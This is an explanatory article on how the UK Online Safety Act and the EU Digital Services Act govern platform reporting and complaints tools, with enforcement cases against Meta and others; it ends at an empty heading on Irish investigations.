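# Platform safety features: the legal duties to make them easy to find and use, and the evidence on whether people do

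## What platform safety features are, and which laws govern them

Platform safety features are tools that social networks, video sites, messaging apps and online games give users to reduce harm to themselves or others. Most large platforms offered some of these tools long before any law required them. The UK's Online Safety Act and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now require platforms to provide some of these tools, make them easy for users to find, and ensure that they work.

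### The main kinds of feature

A reporting tool, such as the "Report" option in the menu beside a post on X, lets a user flag a post or an account to the platform. A complaint is a user's challenge to a decision the platform has already made. For example, a user can ask Instagram for a second review after it removes their photo.

Blocking cuts off contact with another account. On Instagram, a blocked person cannot see the blocker's profile or send them messages, while muting only hides the other person's posts without notifying them. Comment controls determine who may reply to a user's posts, and a YouTube creator can use them to turn off comments under a video. Content controls, such as Instagram's sensitive-content setting, change how much of a certain kind of material a user sees, whoever posted it. Time limits, such as TikTok's daily screen-time limit, interrupt a session after a chosen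 number of minutes.

Feed controls affect which posts appear and in what order. They range from small adjustments, such as pressing "Not interested" on a YouTube suggestion, to much larger ones, such as switching to a feed that ignores the user's past behaviour. Machine-learning systems rank these feeds by predicting what each person will watch, like or share, so feed controls give users some control over an AI system.

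When users submit a report or complaint, they depend on the platform's staff or software to act on it. A block or filter takes effect as soon as the user sets it, if the software works.

### What the two laws cover

The *Online Safety Act 2023* applies mainly to "user-to-user services", meaning internet services on which one user may come across content that another user has created, uploaded or shared. These include social media, dating apps and online games. The Act also covers search engines and sites that publish pornography. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Act. Its *New rules for online services* explains that companies of any size, based in any country, are in scope if their service has a significant number of UK users or treats the UK as a target market. In *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), Ofcom put the number of services in scope at more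 than 100,000.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most severe cases, it can ask a court to order payment or advertising firms to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to limit access to it. So far it has used these powers mostly on matters other than safety tools. The fines listed for the summer of 2026 in *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running record of the regime, went to pornography providers without proper age checks, some of which had also ignored Ofcom's requests for information. The largest fine was £730,000.

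The Act became law in October 2023, but its duties are taking effect in stages. Those on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025 and those on protecting children in July 2025. The last stage concerns Category 1 services, which will have to give adults more control over what they see. A platform is in Category 1 if it uses a recommender system (software that selects and ranks content for each user) and has more than 34 million monthly UK users. The threshold drops to 7 million if people can also forward or share other users' posts. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, first published in July 2026, has eleven Category 1 entries, including TikTok, Snapchat, X, YouTube, WhatsApp and Roblox. Ofcom's consultation on a draft code for their extra duties, *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026), ran until 2 October 2026.

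The EU's law is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022). As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. All intermediaries, including companies that only carry data, have a few basic duties. Services that store users' content have more, online platforms have more still, and very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have the most. Other EU laws and the laws of the member states, not the DSA, define what content is illegal.

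The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the main supervisor of the very large platforms. National regulators called digital services coordinators supervise the rest, each covering the companies established in its country. Ireland's is Coimisiún na Meán, which can impose fines and daily penalties and can ask the High Court to block a service, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The duties began to apply to the first very large platforms in late August 2023 and to other services on 17 February 2024.

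### How a UK code of practice works

The UK Act sets duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to codes of practice, which list measures that Ofcom recommends. Ofcom consults on a draft and sends it to the Secretary of State, who lays it before Parliament. Either House then has 40 days to reject it. If neither does, Ofcom issues the code, which comes into force 21 days later.

Platforms do not have to follow a code, but under section 49 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must treat a platform that adopts the measures relevant to it as complying with the duty those measures serve. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. A platform may choose its own measures instead, but it must then keep a record of them, explain how they meet the duty, and pay particular regard to free expression and privacy. Ofcom may still find those measures inadequate.

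A platform that takes this route complies by adopting the measures, whatever their effect. If it builds the reporting tool exactly as the code describes, it has met the duty even if threats on the service stay as common as before.

Ofcom recorded objections to this arrangement in *Our approach to developing Codes measures*. Companies including Airbnb, Booking.com, Meta and Reddit warned that it could lead to unnecessary or even counterproductive changes, made only to be sure of compliance. The children's charities Barnardo's and the NSPCC feared that companies would have no incentive to go further than the codes and might even roll back existing protections. The Online Safety Act Network, a civil society group, identified what looks like the most serious gap, which is that a company could find a risk in its own assessment, see no measure for it in the code, do nothing and still count as compliant.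 The network asked for a general measure requiring companies to address every risk they had identified.

Section 49 does seem to allow that result. Ofcom published a first set of measures quickly and has kept adding to it, but the process is slow. In May 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services check uploads against digital fingerprints of known intimate images, to stop people sharing them without consent. The measure came into force on 30 September, at least four months after the decision and longer after the first proposal.

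### Findings, commitments and decisions in the EU

The Commission cannot offer an equivalent safe harbour for the DSA's reporting and design duties, so much of the guidance on what those duties mean in practice comes from its enforcement cases. The weight of each case depends on the stage it has reached.

The Commission usually begins with requests for information and may then open formal proceedings. If it suspects a breach, it can set out its provisional view in preliminary findings. The company pays no fine at this stage. It may inspect the case file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act (2026) over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in part because users lacked adequate tools for reporting them. Meta can still contest all of these findings.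 The Commission had issued 13 sets of preliminary findings by June 2026, according to *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions* (Newman and Brandstätter, 2026).

A company can also end all or part of a case by offering to change its practices. If the Commission accepts the offer, it makes the commitments legally binding. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, describes this as in effect a settlement, in which the company avoids a fine and the Commission gets changes without having to prove a breach. When the Commission accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, it warned that breaking any of them would immediately count as a breach of the DSA (*Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*, republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles). Meta's promise to simplify its reporting tools, which the Commission made binding on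 30 November 2026, has the same status.

A non-compliance decision is the Commission's final finding that a company broke the law. The Commission can fine the company, order it to change the service, and impose periodic penalties if it does not obey. It issued its first such decision on 5 December 2025, fining X €120 million (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). One of the three breaches was the paid blue checkmark, which the Commission found deceptive. X had 60 working days to say how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches. In May 2026, the Commission fined Temu, another shopping site, €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products.

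A single investigation can produce more than one of these outcomes. The Commission's TikTok case covered both advertising transparency and addictive design. The advertising part ended in binding commitments in December 2025. TikTok rejected the Commission's preliminary findings on addictive design as meritless, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*.

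### From a feature to a protected user

A code or a decision does not protect anyone by itself. A safety feature helps only if it exists, the user knows about it, finds it and completes the steps it requires, and it then has the promised effect.

A local councillor might follow a link on her phone, find a post in which a stranger names her street and threatens to visit, and want the post removed.

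The right tool may not be available to her, because some services accept reports only from people with an account and she may not have one. If she does, she may not know that she can report a threat, perhaps because she thinks reporting is for spam. Or she may know about reporting but be unable to find the option because it is behind an unlabelled icon. Discoverability, meaning how readily a user learns of a feature and reaches it, covers both of these problems. Ofcom noted them in its September 2026 audit of livestreaming services, which, according to Reed Smith's summary, found that safety tools had low visibility and reporting took substantial effort.

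Next, the effort involved can stop the councillor. A task's interaction cost is the effort it takes, counted in clicks, screens and scrolling. Reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram has taken 11 to 20 clicks, which Meta has now promised to cut to two, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Some of this effort may come from careless design, and some from a dark pattern, an interface design that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise impairs their free choice. If the form warns her to see a lawyer before going on, she may well close it.

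If she sends the report, the platform may reject it, or take the post down after a week, when everyone in her town has seen it. Outsiders can rarely observe how a platform responds to reports. Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) describes one exception, X, which now reports to Ofcom every quarter on what it does when users flag suspected hate and terror content.

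An attempt to report a threat can fail at several steps, and the losses compound. Suppose 100 people want to report a threat on a platform that has a reporting tool. If 80 know of the tool, three-quarters of those find it, half of those finish the form, and the platform acts on half the reports, then 15 people get the result they wanted (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15). These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to real ones. A better-placed button increases only the share of people who find the tool. Even if everyone who knew of the tool found it, only 20 people would get the result they wanted.

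Companies and researchers most readily quote uptake, the share of eligible users who use a feature or turn it on. In this example uptake is 30%, because 30 of the 100 sent a report, and that is twice the share who got help. Low uptake is also hard to interpret without knowing who wanted the feature. If 2% of users switch on a content filter, the other 98% may include people who never heard of it, people who gave up looking for it and people who are content with what they see.

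A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. If the platform hides abusive replies from strangers by default, the councillor does not have to know about the filter, find it or switch it on. The filter may still miss the threat, and it may hide messages from residents that she would have wanted to read. A default also cannot report the post for her, so she still has to know about the reporting tool, find it and use it.

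## What the law requires of reporting and complaints tools

A councillor who wants a platform to take down a threat has rights under both the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act. Ofcom's codes under the UK Act give platforms more detailed instructions about the reporting tool, but the DSA gives her more rights after she reports the threat. Under the DSA, the platform must tell her what it decided and, unless it is a small company, let her challenge a refusal.

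### The EU's notice-and-action mechanism

Article 16 of the DSA requires every hosting service to have a tool for reporting illegal content, known as a notice-and-action mechanism. A hosting service is one that stores information at a user's request, so the duty covers file-storage sites and web hosts as well as social networks. Under the final text published by the Council of the EU, "any individual or entity" must be able to notify the host of specific items they consider illegal. The mechanism must be "easy to access and user-friendly", and people must be able to complete the whole notice electronically.

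The host must also make it easy to send a notice that contains:

- the reasons why the person believes the content is illegal
- its exact location, such as a web address
- the person's name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse offences
- a statement that the person believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

These details matter because Article 6 protects hosts from liability for illegal content they do not know about. A notice counts as knowledge if it would let a diligent host recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The host must then act quickly or lose its protection. Article 16 obliges the host to decide on the notice, but the pressure to remove the post comes from the risk of liability. A notice about a clear threat that names the councillor's street creates that pressure, while a vague notice about a possibly defamatory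 joke may not. Das NETTZ (2025), a German organisation that works against online hate, therefore slightly overstates the duty when it describes the DSA as requiring platforms to remove illegal content without delay once someone reports it.

Asking for a name could deter a woman from reporting a man who threatened her, since he might learn that she reported him. The DSA's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, justify the request as a guard against misuse. They also state that the host should reveal her identity to him only where that is necessary to establish that the content is illegal, as in a copyright dispute.

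Article 20 also requires online platforms, meaning hosts that spread users' content to the public, to run a complaints system. It does not apply to small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless they run a very large platform. Under the wording in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the system must be "easy to access, user-friendly", and the platform must handle complaints in a timely and non-arbitrary way. The recitals rule out formal requirements, such as having to cite the relevant law, and call for human review where the platform uses automated tools. A user can also take the dispute to court or to an independent settlement body, whose decision does not bind either side.

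### The UK duties

The UK Act treats a report as one kind of complaint. Ofcom uses "appeal" for a user's challenge to action the platform has taken against their post or account.

Section 20 requires platforms to use systems that "allow users and affected persons to easily report" illegal content. On services that children are likely to use, the systems must also cover legal content that is harmful to children, such as posts encouraging eating disorders. The UK duty is wider than Article 16, which covers only illegal content.

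Section 21 requires a complaints procedure that leads to appropriate action and is "easy to access, easy to use (including by children) and transparent". It must accept reports and appeals, as well as complaints that the platform is neglecting its duties on illegal content or free expression. Users can also complain if software hides or demotes their posts in ways the terms of service do not allow. On services likely to be used by children, people can challenge an age check that wrongly denies them access. Both sections apply to user-to-user services of every size.

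### How Ofcom turned "easy" into design instructions

Two Ofcom codes set out the detailed measures. The *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) contains 14 reporting and complaints measures, which follow the set that Ofcom settled in December 2024. This version is a consolidated draft, and some of its amendments were not yet in force when Ofcom published it in June. The *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* repeats most of the 14 measures for content harmful to children. Ofcom issued that code on 4 July 2025, according to its *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026).

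Both codes require the tool for reporting a particular post to be "clearly accessible in relation to that content". When the travel search company Skyscanner objected to placing a report button beside every search result, Ofcom replied in its December 2024 statement that the measure did not require one. Platforms may choose another design if people can easily find the tool from the content. Ofcom also concluded in the statement that prominent text and icons close to the content would encourage reports, but it left this out of the code.

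Every platform also needs a second way for people to complain, so that they can report a fault when the reporting tool is broken. For a small service, an email address can be enough. The New Zealand Classification Office recommended a "single front door" to avoid a fragmented system, and Ofcom allows one combined form for most purposes, provided that people can tell how to use it for each kind of complaint.

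Ofcom initially proposed in its consultation that the complaints process should have as few steps as reasonably practicable. Meta argued that this could prevent platforms from adding logical steps, and Google argued that making the process easy to understand matters more than the number of clicks. The final code permits "reasonably necessary steps" and sets no maximum.

Google's argument was reasonable, since three short screens with plain questions can be easier than one crowded page. But the change weakened the test. Under the first version, a regulator could have asked whether a shorter form was practicable. Now a platform can defend a question by showing that its moderators need the answer, even if the question makes many people give up.

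The codes also require platforms to accept supporting information with complaints. Refuge, a charity for survivors of domestic abuse, told Ofcom about women who had moved house and then received pictures of their new front doors. Without that context, a moderator would have no reason to remove the pictures. Google and LinkedIn questioned whether platforms could or should accept extra material with every complaint. Ofcom lets platforms choose the format, so a text box may be enough. Refuge also pointed out that survivors usually have to report messages one at a time, though an abuser may have sent hundreds. Survivors can use the supporting information to describe the pattern, but the codes do not require platforms to let them report all the messages together.

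End-to-end encrypted services, on which the company cannot normally read messages, must follow the same instructions. Ofcom suggests that their reporting tools could automatically attach a copy of the reported message and the messages around it.

### Who must be able to use the tool

The codes specifically require the tools to work for disabled people who navigate with a keyboard or rely on a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud. If the report icon has no text label in the page's code, a blind user may hear only the word "button". Platforms must also consider industry standards. Ofcom mentions the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which many websites follow, but the codes do not require platforms to meet any particular level of them.

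The wording must suit the reading age of the youngest person allowed to use the service without a parent's consent, so a platform open to 13-year-olds needs a form they can follow. Ofcom expects this to help adults with learning difficulties too. Meta warned that simpler wording could reduce transparency, but Ofcom answered that platforms can give the same amount of information in words their users understand. Ofcom also expects a service with many UK users who do not speak English to offer other languages, though it leaves the choice to the company.

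Children also worry that the person they report will find out. In Ofcom's research, some believed that the platform would send their details to that person. Services likely to be used by children must therefore let people check, before they send a report, what the platform will disclose and to whom. This applies if the service is large (more than 7 million monthly UK users) or has a medium or high risk of any relevant harm. Ofcom estimated the one-off cost at about £400 to £9,000.

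The children's charity NSPCC warned that children might not report without a guarantee of anonymity. Ofcom declined to require one, partly because a platform may need a child's identity to make a welfare referral. A guarantee could also be impossible to keep when only one other person saw the message. Snap wanted the information measure extended to all services, arguing that adults also hold back from reporting for fear of exposure. Ofcom kept the measure limited because its evidence of a benefit concerned children, though this doesn't show that adults are less worried.

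Both laws give people without an account a right to report. The UK Act does not require a user to be registered, and it also protects "affected persons" who do not use the service. These include the subject of a post, members of a group it targets, parents, and adults helping another adult to use the service. The councillor qualifies in the UK because the post is about her, and in the EU as "any individual".

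Someone who is not logged in may still get a worse reporting tool. If the platform hides a post from logged-out visitors, they cannot use the report button beside it. Ofcom accepts a form in a help centre or, for a small service, an email address, and leaves the choice to the platform. LinkedIn warned that people could abuse logged-out reporting unless companies designed it carefully.

Article 16 contains no separate test for disabled people or children. The DSA's recitals leave disability access largely to voluntary codes of conduct. Its explicit rule on wording for children, in Article 14, covers how services aimed at minors or used mainly by them explain restrictions on their use. A regulator could argue that a form is not "user-friendly" if a blind person cannot complete it, but it would have to rely on Article 16's general wording.

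### What happens after a report

| | DSA | UK Act and Ofcom's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of receipt | Without undue delay, if the person gave electronic contact details | Large services and those with a medium or high risk of any relevant harm, unless the person opts out |
| Estimate of how long a decision will take | Not required | Required from the same services |
| Telling the person the decision | Without undue delay, with information on how to challenge it | Not required |
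| Fixed deadline for a decision | None | None |
| Challenge if the platform refuses to act | Complaint to the platform for at least six months, except on small platforms | No appeal against the refusal |

Ofcom considered requiring platforms to let people check the progress of their reports or to send them updates, but preferred the simpler option of acknowledging the report. Services likely to be used by children must also say whether they will tell the person the outcome, so a platform can comply by telling a child that it will not.

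The man who posted the threat can appeal if the platform removes it, but the councillor cannot appeal if the platform leaves it up. A large platform must also track how quickly and accurately it decides appeals like his. The councillor can report the post again or complain that the platform is failing in its legal duties. The platform must pass a complaint about its duties to a suitable team, which will handle it within a period the company has chosen.

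Time limits are flexible in both systems. The DSA's recitals expect a host to act without delay on an alleged threat to someone's life or safety, so the councillor's notice should be handled before one about a counterfeit handbag. In the UK, platforms that are large or have several kinds of risk set their own targets and priorities for reviewing content. Other platforms must consider reports promptly.

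EU regulators can give "trusted flagger" status to expert organisations, but not to individuals, and platforms must deal with trusted flaggers' notices first. The UK code requires large services with a medium or high risk of fraud to offer a dedicated reporting channel to listed public bodies, including the National Crime Agency. UK platforms may disregard plainly unfounded reports, but only under a written policy that they review every year for mistakes.

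### Three standards that are easy to confuse

When a company says that users can report content, it may mean only that a reporting tool exists. A stricter standard is that the tool follows a design instruction, such as a requirement to work with a screen reader. The strictest is that people who try to report succeed. A platform could meet the first two standards even if half the people who start the form abandon it. Sekwenz et al. (2025) make a similar distinction in their study of how usability and compliance interact under Article 16.

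Both laws require the tool to exist. The DSA also requires it to be "easy to access and user-friendly", but gives no detailed design instructions. Evidence that users fail to use the tool successfully could help a regulator prove a breach, but Article 16 doesn't set a required success rate.

The UK Act's wording comes closer to the strictest standard, because section 20 requires a system that allows people to report easily. But a platform that follows Ofcom's codes is judged on whether it has met their design instructions instead of on how easily people can report. This safe harbour would make it difficult for Ofcom to act on poor completion rates alone. Ofcom could more easily do so against a platform that had chosen its own measures. It acknowledges that no service can guarantee that every user will find reporting easy. The Act separately requires Ofcom to publish a report on platforms'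 reporting and complaints procedures.

Success can also mean getting the content removed. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a European Parliament parliamentary question, cites an investigation in which platforms removed only 57% of reported illegal content, even after the investigators had used every available remedy. Of the complaints against refusals to remove content, 24% succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a group that studies disinformation, traces the question to a report by HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online.

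Those figures suggest that many people who complete the form still do not get the result they want. The figures alone do not establish a breach, because platforms could argue that some of the remaining content was lawful, and the DSA does not require them to uphold any particular share of notices. The same investigation found decisions still outstanding after 90 or even 180 days, which is stronger evidence of a breach because a platform must give a timely decision even when it rejects a notice.

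### The US rule on intimate images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, does set a standard for the result, but only for intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to offer a removal process and explain it clearly and conspicuously in plain language. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends a written request with a signature, which can be electronic. The request must include information to help the platform find the image, a brief good-faith statement that the person did not consent to publication, and contact details.

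The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows of. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. Neither Article 16 nor Ofcom's reporting measures set a comparable deadline.

The US request also requires less than an EU notice, since the person does not have to explain why the image is illegal. But the Act gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal to the platform. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have warned that companies will remove lawful material to avoid missing the 48-hour deadline. The 48 hours start only when the platform receives a valid request, so the deadline does not help someone who never finds the form. The councillor could not use the process because a written threat is not an intimate image.

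### Report options behind menus and gestures

Many apps put "Report" behind a three-dot icon, and some require a long press on a message. Neither Article 16 nor Ofcom's reporting measures mention these designs, so whether they comply depends on the general wording of those provisions.

Putting the reporting tool in a three-dot menu attached to the post probably satisfies the UK codes. The menu is next to the content, adds only one tap, and falls within the freedom Ofcom gave designers. The counterargument is that new users can't tell from three dots that the menu contains a reporting tool, so the tool may not be "clearly accessible".

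A long press is harder to defend, because nothing on the screen shows that the option exists. A person using a keyboard may also be unable to perform the gesture. A platform that offers no other route to the option seems to fail the instruction on assistive technology.

In the EU, Coimisiún na Meán (2024), the Irish regulator, describes Article 16 of the Digital Services Act as requiring "identifiable, easy to access and user-friendly" ways to report. The word "identifiable" is not in Article 16(1). It would favour a visible label, but a court could read the article more narrowly than the regulator does. Hidden or lengthy reporting routes may also raise questions of deceptive design under Article 25. The Commission's charges against Meta, reported in Engadget's *EU charges Meta and TikTok over failures to tackle illegal content*, concern a similar issue.

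### Separate forms for illegal content and house rules

Platforms often have one route for reporting breaches of their own rules and another for reporting illegal content. The DSA permits this, and its recitals mention both. But a user who sees a threat may not know which to choose, and the choice affects the platform's duties to her.

*Follow Me to Unregulated Waters!* (2024), an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, argues that major platforms take advantage of this. It contends that they steer people towards weak reports under their house rules and deter them from sending formal notices, using TikTok as its example and drawing on work with HateAid. In its view, this design breaches Article 16(1) because a mechanism that people are discouraged from using is not easy to access.

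That argument is persuasive where the legal route is much longer or harder to find. A house-rules report may not contain enough to give the platform legal knowledge of the illegal content, and the platform may not treat it as a notice that requires a confirmation and a decision. But "unregulated" goes slightly too far, because the recitals would let someone who reported a breach of house rules use the Article 20 complaints system too. A platform could avoid most of the problem with a single form that asks for the details a notice needs whenever the user thinks the content may be illegal.

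The distinction matters less in the UK, where a platform may remove a reported post for breaking its own rules without deciding whether it is also a crime. One form can therefore serve both purposes. The councillor does not have to classify the threat, as long as the form lets her report it as illegal and the platform reviews it.

### AI chatbots with shared content

Whether the UK duties cover a chatbot depends on who can see the content. A private conversation with a chatbot does not make the app a user-to-user service under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, because no other user can see it. Other parts of the Act, such as those on search services, may still apply. If the app lets people publish their conversations, images or custom characters for others to use, it is a user-to-user service. Ofcom took the same view in an open letter to online services in November 2024.

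The service then needs a reporting tool that people can easily find from the shared item. Supporting information is especially useful here because a character might produce abuse only after a certain prompt, and a moderator who opens its profile could see nothing wrong.

The DSA has a similar result for a different reason. A service that stores a conversation or character at a user's request is hosting that material, so Article 16 applies. Whether Article 16 covers a chatbot's private reply is less certain, because the company's own model produced the reply and the definition of hosting covers information that a user provides. A person who receives illegal material from a chatbot in a private chat may therefore have no clear right to send an Article 16 notice, but would have one if another user published the same reply on the service.

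## Extra steps and deceptive design in reporting tools: the enforcement cases

EU regulators have treated long reporting processes and wording that discourages reports as possible breaches of the DSA. They rely on Article 16, which requires reporting tools to be easy to access, and Article 25, which bans deceptive design.

### What Article 25 prohibits

Article 25 of the DSA bans online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that a form misled anyone if its design made it materially harder to choose freely. The regulator probably doesn't have to prove intent either, since the DSA's recitals describe dark patterns as practices that impair choice "either on purpose or in effect".

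The word "materially" is open to interpretation. A single "Are you sure?" screen probably wouldn't meet that standard, but a series of them might. The article lets the Commission issue guidelines and suggests three subjects: making one option more prominent than another, asking again after the user has already chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. None of these is about reporting, so companies have to rely on the enforcement cases for guidance.

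Article 25 applies only to online platforms and exempts small companies, but Article 16 applies to every host. A file-storage service with a confusing reporting form could breach Article 16 without being subject to Article 25.

Article 25 also exempts practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how traders treat consumers, or by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For example, consumer law covers a false countdown timer in an online shop, and data protection law covers a cookie banner that hides the "reject" button. The exemption prevents two sets of rules from applying to the same design, but it also removes many of the best-known dark patterns from Article 25.

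The scope of the exception depends on what "covered" means. It could apply only to practices that the other laws prohibit, or to everything those laws regulate. Under the second reading, the exception could be very broad, because the Commission's guidance on the consumer directive treats even a decision to keep scrolling as a commercial decision.

Reporting tools are among the clearer cases for applying Article 25 under either reading, because a person who reports a threat is not buying anything or consenting to the use of her data. A platform could reply that the form is part of the service it supplies to consumers, but many people who report content, such as a charity's staff, are not acting as consumers.

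The Commission applied Article 25 in a final decision when it fined X over its paid checkmark, but it has not yet made a final finding that a reporting tool breached the article.

### The German precedent

Germany had a rule against hidden reporting forms before the DSA. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to offer an easily recognisable, directly accessible and permanently available procedure for complaints about unlawful content. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish figures on those complaints every six months.

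Facebook users could flag a post from the menu beside it or look for a separate NetzDG form elsewhere on the site. In its first report, covering the first half of 2018, Facebook counted 886 complaints about 1,704 pieces of content, all made through the separate form. Twitter and YouTube had built the NetzDG option into their ordinary reporting menus, and each counted more than 200,000 complaints.

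In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing an incomplete report on complaints about illegal content. The office considered Facebook's form for these complaints too hidden, and concluded that the report left out many complaints because users had sent them through the ordinary flagging tool. The fine did not cover the form's design. Facebook maintained that its report complied with the law and said the law was unclear.

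The difference in numbers suggests that a company can move reports out of the legal route by making another route easier to find, and then publish a low count of legal complaints. It does not measure how many people the hidden form deterred, because the three networks had different users and people on Facebook were still flagging posts. The same concern about two routes has come up again under the DSA, which replaced most of the NetzDG in 2024.

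### The Commission's case against Meta

The Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The case covered reporting and appeals as well as deceptive advertisements, disinformation and the visibility of political content.

Nearly eighteen months later, on 24 October 2025, the Commission provisionally found against Meta on those two parts, saying that Facebook and Instagram had failed to give users simple ways to report illegal content or an effective way to challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

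The Commission criticised Meta's reporting tools for adding unnecessary steps, demanding more information than the DSA requires, and appearing to use dark patterns. It called the design potentially "confusing and dissuading", according to an account republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. The Commission thought this might make Meta's system for flagging and removing illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, ineffective. Its officials had received "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*.

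The Commission found that users could appeal a decision by Meta but could not explain why it was wrong or supply evidence. For example, a user whose photo Meta had mistaken for an advertisement for illegal goods had no way to explain what the photo showed.

Meta denied breaching the DSA. It said it had already changed its reporting options and appeals process since the law took effect, and was confident that these changes met the requirements. It nevertheless went on to offer further changes, and the Commission made them binding on 30 November 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta has four months to put them into effect, which gives it until the end of March 2027. The Brussels Times lists what it must do:

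- make the tool for reporting illegal content reachable in two clicks, where it took 11 to 20
- fill in details such as the user's name and the post's web address for people who are logged in
- let users choose from common categories, such as fraud, scams and illegal goods, so that they no longer have to write a legal explanation
- clearly separate reports of illegal content from reports about Meta's own rules
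- remove "emotionally manipulative" language, including messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer before they report
- give people who appeal a text box and let them attach up to three files.

The lawyer message shows why counting clicks is not enough. It might add no clicks and still stop someone who would have put up with ten more screens. Legal advice costs money and takes time, so the message was likely to deter honest people as well as careless or malicious ones. Meta could still have defended it as useful information, since a notice is a formal statement about another person's conduct.

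Accounts of the two-click promise differ on what the two clicks cover. The Brussels Times says they take a user to the reporting tool. Kitson (2026), in *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, says they are enough to make the report. The first version is more plausible, because a user who has to pick a category and press "send" would use two clicks on the form alone. If so, a full report will take more than two clicks, though it should still take far fewer than before.

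### One report, before and after

Suppose the councillor is logged in to Facebook on her phone and wants to report the post that names her street.

Under the old design, she could use the menu beside the post to report a breach of Facebook's rules and believe she had sent a legal notice. To send one, she needed the illegal-content form, which was 11 to 20 clicks away. There she had to give her name and the post's web address, which is awkward in an app that doesn't display addresses. She also had to explain why the post was illegal, although she might not know which law it broke, and she might see a suggestion to consult a lawyer. If she gave up at any point, Meta received no notice.

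After the change, she should reach the form in two clicks and find her name and the address already filled in. She picks a category and sends the report without seeing a message about lawyers.

If 5% of people gave up at each click, 46 out of 100 would complete a 15-click route (0.95¹⁵ = 0.46), compared with 90 for a two-click route (0.95² = 0.90). The 5% is invented, and the real rate would vary between steps. More people may give up at a box that requires a legal argument than over ten quick taps.

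She will still have to decide whether the threat is "illegal" or "against the rules", and separating the two more clearly helps only if people without legal training can understand the labels. The categories named so far cover fraud and illegal goods, so she also needs Meta to add one for threats. If she has no account, she will have to type her name because Meta cannot fill it in.

Choosing a category may also produce a weaker notice than a written explanation would. The threat against the councillor is probably plain enough to give Meta legal knowledge of it without an explanation. A false claim that she took a bribe needs an explanation, because a moderator can't tell from the post that it is false. The best form would let her add an explanation but not require one.

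The changes to appeals may help the man who wrote the post more than they help the councillor. The Brussels Times describes the text box and attachments as tools for people challenging the removal or demotion of a post. The DSA also gives the councillor a right to complain if Meta leaves the threat up, and a text box would be as useful to her as to him.

### Reporting a child's account and reporting scam advertisements

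The Commission has criticised two more of Meta's reporting tools, in both cases under duties other than Articles 16 and 25.

The minimum age on Facebook and Instagram is 13, and anyone who thinks an account belongs to a younger child can report it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 29 April, describes the reporting tool as hard to use. People need up to seven clicks to open the form, which Meta does not pre-fill with their details. Meta often does not follow up reports properly, so the child can keep using the service without any check.

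An account held by a 12-year-old breaks Meta's rules but is not in itself illegal content, so the promise of two clicks for illegal content does not obviously apply to it. The Commission relied instead on the duties of very large platforms to assess and reduce risks and to protect minors. The reporting tool matters because children can get past Meta's other safeguard by entering a false date of birth when they sign up. The Commission cites evidence that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 use Instagram or Facebook. Meta disputes the allegations.

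A shorter form would do little here unless Meta also acted on the reports. Meta would then need to guard against misuse, since a classmate could falsely report a 15-year-old to get her account suspended. An age check after the report would work better than a long form, which a determined bully will finish anyway.

The European Commission made the other criticism on 3 December 2026, three days after it accepted Meta's commitments. In its preliminary findings on scam advertisements, it suggested that Meta let users "easily report high volumes" of suspected scams. Scammers can post advertisements in bulk through fake accounts, so a person who sees 40 versions of the same scam would have to repeat even a two-click process 40 times to report them all. Refuge raised a similar problem with Ofcom on behalf of women who receive hundreds of abusive messages.

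### The Irish investigations

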